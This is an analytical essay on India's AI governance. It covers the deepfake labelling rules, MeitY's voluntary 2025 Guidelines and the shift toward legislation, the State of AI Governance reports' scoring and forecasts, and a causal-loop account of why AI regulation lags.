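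The evidence supports the part of the prediction about society better than the part about the government. A label on a faked video protects a film star or a bank customer as much as a minister, and the labelling duty applies whether or not the content criticises anyone in power. The three-hour deadline is more relevant to the government's own interests. It leaves a platform hardly any time to check whether a removal notice is lawful, and the easiest response is to take the material down. Goswami and colleagues do not mention the deadline when they score the prediction, though it supports their verdict better than the labels do.

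## Guidelines instead of a law, and whether the state can enforce them

The labelling rules bind companies, but MeitY chose voluntary guidelines for most other risks from AI. It released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, the month after it published the draft labelling rules. Within a year the IT minister was saying that India needed an AI law after all.

### What MeitY chose in November 2025

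The Guidelines contain seven principles for managing AI and recommendations in six areas. MeitY expects existing statutes to deal with most harms, sector regulators to handle the risks in their own fields, and companies to adopt further safeguards voluntarily. On 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The government named bias, exclusion and limited transparency among the possible harms, and said the IT Act and the data protection laws could address many of them.

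Both sets of laws leave gaps. Goswami and colleagues note that the data protection statute does not apply to publicly available data and makes exceptions for research and statistics. It therefore gives people little control over models trained on what they have posted in public. The IT Act's safe harbour protects companies that carry other people's material. Nadkarni (2026) reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that when a member of Parliament asked in mid-2026 whether chatbots qualify, Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, replied that it depends on the service and on what the AI system does. His answer may be legally correct, but it gives companies little basis for planning.

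The Guidelines also provided for a new AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, and a new AI Safety Institute to test systems and work on standards.

MeitY set up the first in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group. The IT minister chairs it, and its ten members include the chief economic adviser, the heads of the telecom and science departments and a representative of the national security secretariat, according to Vikaspedia's *India Establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for Unified National Strategy* (2026). The list includes nobody from the central bank, the securities regulator or the health ministry, which is odd for a group that has to coordinate sector regulators.

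The group can issue guidelines on companies' compliance with Indian law and study where the law needs amending. Its published terms of reference include no power to fine a company or take a product off the market. It will sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on whether the data, skills and legal framework exist and whether workers could adjust. These criteria measure readiness rather than risk. A face-recognition system could have plenty of data and skilled operators and still do serious harm.

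The Safety Institute is a network of researchers. According to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, universities and companies join a central hub to take up projects under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. Nadkarni reports that by late July 2026 the programme was supporting thirteen projects on subjects such as reducing bias and detecting deepfakes. The results could give regulators better tools, but regulators would still have to use them on systems such as a bank's lending model.

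### The turn towards a law

The government's position began to shift within months. In late April 2026, senior officials expected the new group to push for a single legal framework covering all AI companies operating in India, as Aryan reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026). On 11 June, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said in an interview that India needed a new law because AI had changed the world so much since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026).

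On 3 July, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said that new rules under existing laws had been adequate for early problems such as deepfakes, but that later threats might need a new law and "the time is getting right" (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). Six days later he announced that MeitY would consult interested groups and begin drafting.

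On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that the paper would focus on safety, but that Vaishnaw said legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution" that combines regulation with technology. By 6 December the paper was overdue, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

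Thirteen months after MeitY released the Guidelines, they are still the national framework, and the government has not published a bill. Nobody outside the government knows how broad the law would be. A short statute on deepfakes and a full equivalent of the EU's AI Act would both fit what ministers have said so far.

### How the State of AI Governance reports assess India

The two *State of AI Governance* reports, of April 2025 and February 2026, compare India with the United States, the European Union and China on the same five criteria:

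- Transparency and accountability covers testing, disclosure, licensing, penalties and ways to complain.
- Promotion of innovation covers public funding, skills, research and limits on who may enter the market.
- Geopolitical considerations covers a country's access to the building blocks of AI and its ability to deny them to others.
- Societal wellbeing covers protection from harm and the environmental costs of AI.
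- State capacity to govern covers the money, institutions and skilled people that a country is putting in place to enforce its AI rules.

The authors score each country from 0 to 10 on each criterion and plot the results on a chart. They admit to "some subjectivity" and explain the scores in prose, without weights or a formula, so another team could score the same evidence differently. A high score is not always desirable, since a country does better on the geopolitical criterion if it can keep chips from its rivals. Reddy and colleagues also scored eight companies in the first report, but Goswami and colleagues dropped those scores in the second because the companies' approaches varied too much to measure. The four governments' approaches probably vary too much as well, and the written findings deserve more weight than the chart.

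According to the first report, India had few AI rules outside finance and health. A draft of the Guidelines proposed a Technical Secretariat to monitor harms from AI, but Reddy and colleagues were unsure whether the government would carry this out.

A year later, Goswami and colleagues found that India had more institutions but much the same weakness: it still had no comprehensive law to deal uniformly with risks such as bias or misinformation. They add that implementation "relies on voluntary adoption and lacks dedicated enforcement funding". According to their breakdown of the IndiaAI Mission's budget of about ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion; a crore is ten million), the government set aside 44 percent for computing and 19 percent for a centre to develop Indian models.

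The word "uniformly" matters because only some sectors have a regulator. Suppose biased software turns down one person for a loan and another for a job. The bank answers to the Reserve Bank of India, but most employers have no regulator of that kind, so the rejected job applicant would have to rely on general law.

These findings are descriptive, and neither report recommends a dedicated AI law for India or advises against one. Goswami and colleagues are plainly critical when they write that every major power in 2025 was "betting that winning the AI race matters more than governing it responsibly", but that view is compatible with wanting a new statute or only more money for the existing regulators. They also did not foresee the government's change of course, since none of their three forecasts for India in 2026 is about legislation.

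### The forecast about subsidised computing

In April 2025 Reddy and five co-authors predicted, with high confidence, that the computing power subsidised under the IndiaAI Mission would go underused because too few developers would meet the conditions and the bureaucratic process would get in the way.

Goswami and colleagues marked this prediction as wrong. By February 2026, government-approved vendors were offering 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. The government had allocated over ₹1,200 crore, about a quarter of the five-year computing budget, to more than 300 users, mostly to train Indian models.

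They may have conceded too soon, because the prediction was about use and their evidence only covers how much computing the vendors offered and how much money the government allocated. In late July 2026 the government reported that it had sanctioned 93 lakh (9.3 million) GPU hours for 237 projects, according to Nadkarni. Divided among 38,000 GPUs, that is about 245 hours each, or ten days of continuous work. The figure may leave out part of the scheme, and vendors may rent idle chips to other customers, but it is far from proving that the subsidised capacity is busy.

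The prediction reflects the authors' low expectations of Indian administration, since they thought the state would struggle even to distribute cheap computing. Goswami and colleagues dropped the claim about weak demand but kept the one about bureaucracy, writing without evidence that the application process is still "likely to involve friction". Their doubts have also shifted to adoption, as they now predict with high confidence that India will keep building applications and Indian-language models that few people use.

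Even if every chip were in use, that would be weak evidence that the state can enforce rules, because a government could easily be good at giving subsidies and poor at inspections. Developers who want cheap computing apply for it willingly, while a company under investigation has strong reason to withhold its files and hire good lawyers.

### Reddy's explanation of why regulation comes late

In the July 2026 post, Reddy uses a causal loop diagram to try to explain why governments keep putting speed before safety. Arrows in such a diagram run from causes to effects and show where an effect feeds back into its own cause. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it.

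Both of Reddy's reinforcing loops start from "creative insecurity", a term from Mark Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation*. It describes how a foreign military or economic threat can unite rival groups within a country behind spending on science and technology.

In the first loop, the Build Race, a government that feels threatened supports its AI industry, which attracts investment and makes the country's AI more capable. Its rivals then feel less secure and do the same. In the second, the Sinking Floor, the same insecurity makes states unwilling to accept binding international commitments. The agreements they do reach are too weak for anyone to trust them to restrain a rival, so the insecurity remains.

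The balancing loop is called the Lagging Brake. When harm from AI becomes visible, the public demands oversight and governments regulate. But harms surface slowly, and the growing industry spends more on lobbying, which weakens the rules. The spread of capable models also makes it harder for a regulator to know whom to target.

The mechanism is plausible, but the diagram has no quantities, so it cannot show how long the brake takes to work or which loop is strongest. Some of the evidence is also weak. Reddy cites the AI summits from Bletchley in 2023 to Delhi in 2026 as evidence that commitments are getting weaker, with "the two most capable states walking away in Paris". If those states are the United States and China, this is wrong. *State of AI Governance, 2024*, which Reddy co-wrote, lists China among the 58 countries that signed the Paris declaration and names the US and the UK as the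 ones that refused. China's signature weakens the example but does not refute the theory, because the declaration was not binding.

Reddy says two things could change the outcome. The first is a focusing event, a shock that makes a danger obvious and shortens the delay. Reddy's example is the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. The second is stronger monitoring capacity, which would let governments respond faster.

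Reddy does not discuss India's domestic rules in the post, so applying his argument to them is an inference. India's experience so far suggests that a shock can also slow a government down. MeitY cited advances in AI models when its consultation paper was late, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Taking a few more weeks to understand a new danger is reasonable, but if the drafters start over after every powerful new model, focusing events will lengthen the delay.

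Monitoring seems the better option for India, because the government can build it up without waiting for a crisis. A mid-2026 case that was not about AI shows why monitoring matters. People were misusing a Chinese battery app to disable electric rickshaws remotely. Kumar reports that the government asked Google and Apple to remove three such apps after videos of the stranded rickshaws went viral. Officials could act once they knew of the problem, but they seem to have learned of it from social media.

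For AI, better monitoring could mean requiring hospitals and banks to report serious failures and giving the Safety Institute the staff to test foreign models. The draft Guidelines suggested voluntary incident reports, but companies have a reason not to report embarrassing failures.

### Would binding rules work better?

Supporters of guidelines can point to Europe. According to Goswami and colleagues, Apple and Meta have held back AI features there, citing regulatory uncertainty, and more than 40 large companies asked the EU to pause or delay the strictest parts of the AI Act. This is not strong evidence that the Act itself is bad, because companies have an interest in blaming regulation. It is more telling that only three member states had designated both kinds of national authority needed to apply the Act. If European governments are slow to set up these bodies, India would probably find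 it even harder.

Reddy argues along similar lines about copyright in *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), a solo paper that the Takshashila Institution published in February. Reddy opposes a government committee's plan to make AI developers pay a share of their global revenue for a mandatory licence to train on copyrighted works. A central body would collect the money and pay the creators. Reddy calls this a "License Raj" that would need "massive state capacity", because the body would have to verify the owners of billions of pieces of data and set a fair price without a market. Reddy also warns that start-ups might leave India and small creators might see little of the money. Reddy would instead let developers mine publicly accessible works unless the owner has opted out in a form that software can read. Other material would be left to voluntary licences, with cooperatives to bargain for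 creators. Reddy also wants more expertise for the Competition Commission of India and a stronger court system, so this is an argument for strengthening existing institutions before adding new ones. The proposal's weak point is that creators would have to prove infringement themselves, although developers would have to keep records of their training data.

The first argument for binding rules is that a company can ignore the Guidelines without consequence unless it also breaks another law. Other laws do sometimes help. Nadkarni describes how, on 5 August 2026, the Bombay High Court ordered social media platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked a government minister, Nitin Gadkari, to alleged impropriety. The court also asked why victims of such obvious abuse should need to go to court at all. A minister can find a lawyer within hours, but someone whose job application was rejected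 by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved. Only a duty to disclose the program's use would reliably change that.

Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, want comprehensive legislation that focuses on protecting workers and making India more resilient to geopolitical shocks, such as American restrictions on advanced AI models. These two aims need different tools, because an Indian statute could give workers rights against their employers but could not make the US government lift its restrictions.

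A new law would not by itself provide the missing money for enforcement, and a regulator with no inspectors could leave a statute unenforced as easily as a guideline. But a statute can also give injured people a right to sue, which does not depend on the regulator's budget. That right would be less useful in slow courts, and Reddy's call for faster resolution of copyright cases suggests that delay is a real problem.

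India can change binding rules quickly, which weakens the argument that guidelines are needed for flexibility. MeitY took about four months to turn the labelling rules from a draft into law, using powers that Parliament had already given it. A short AI statute could work the same way, with Parliament setting the main duties and leaving the technical details to rules. But MeitY also used those powers to shorten the deadlines for removing unlawful content, so Parliament would need to set firm limits on what the ministry could change by itself.
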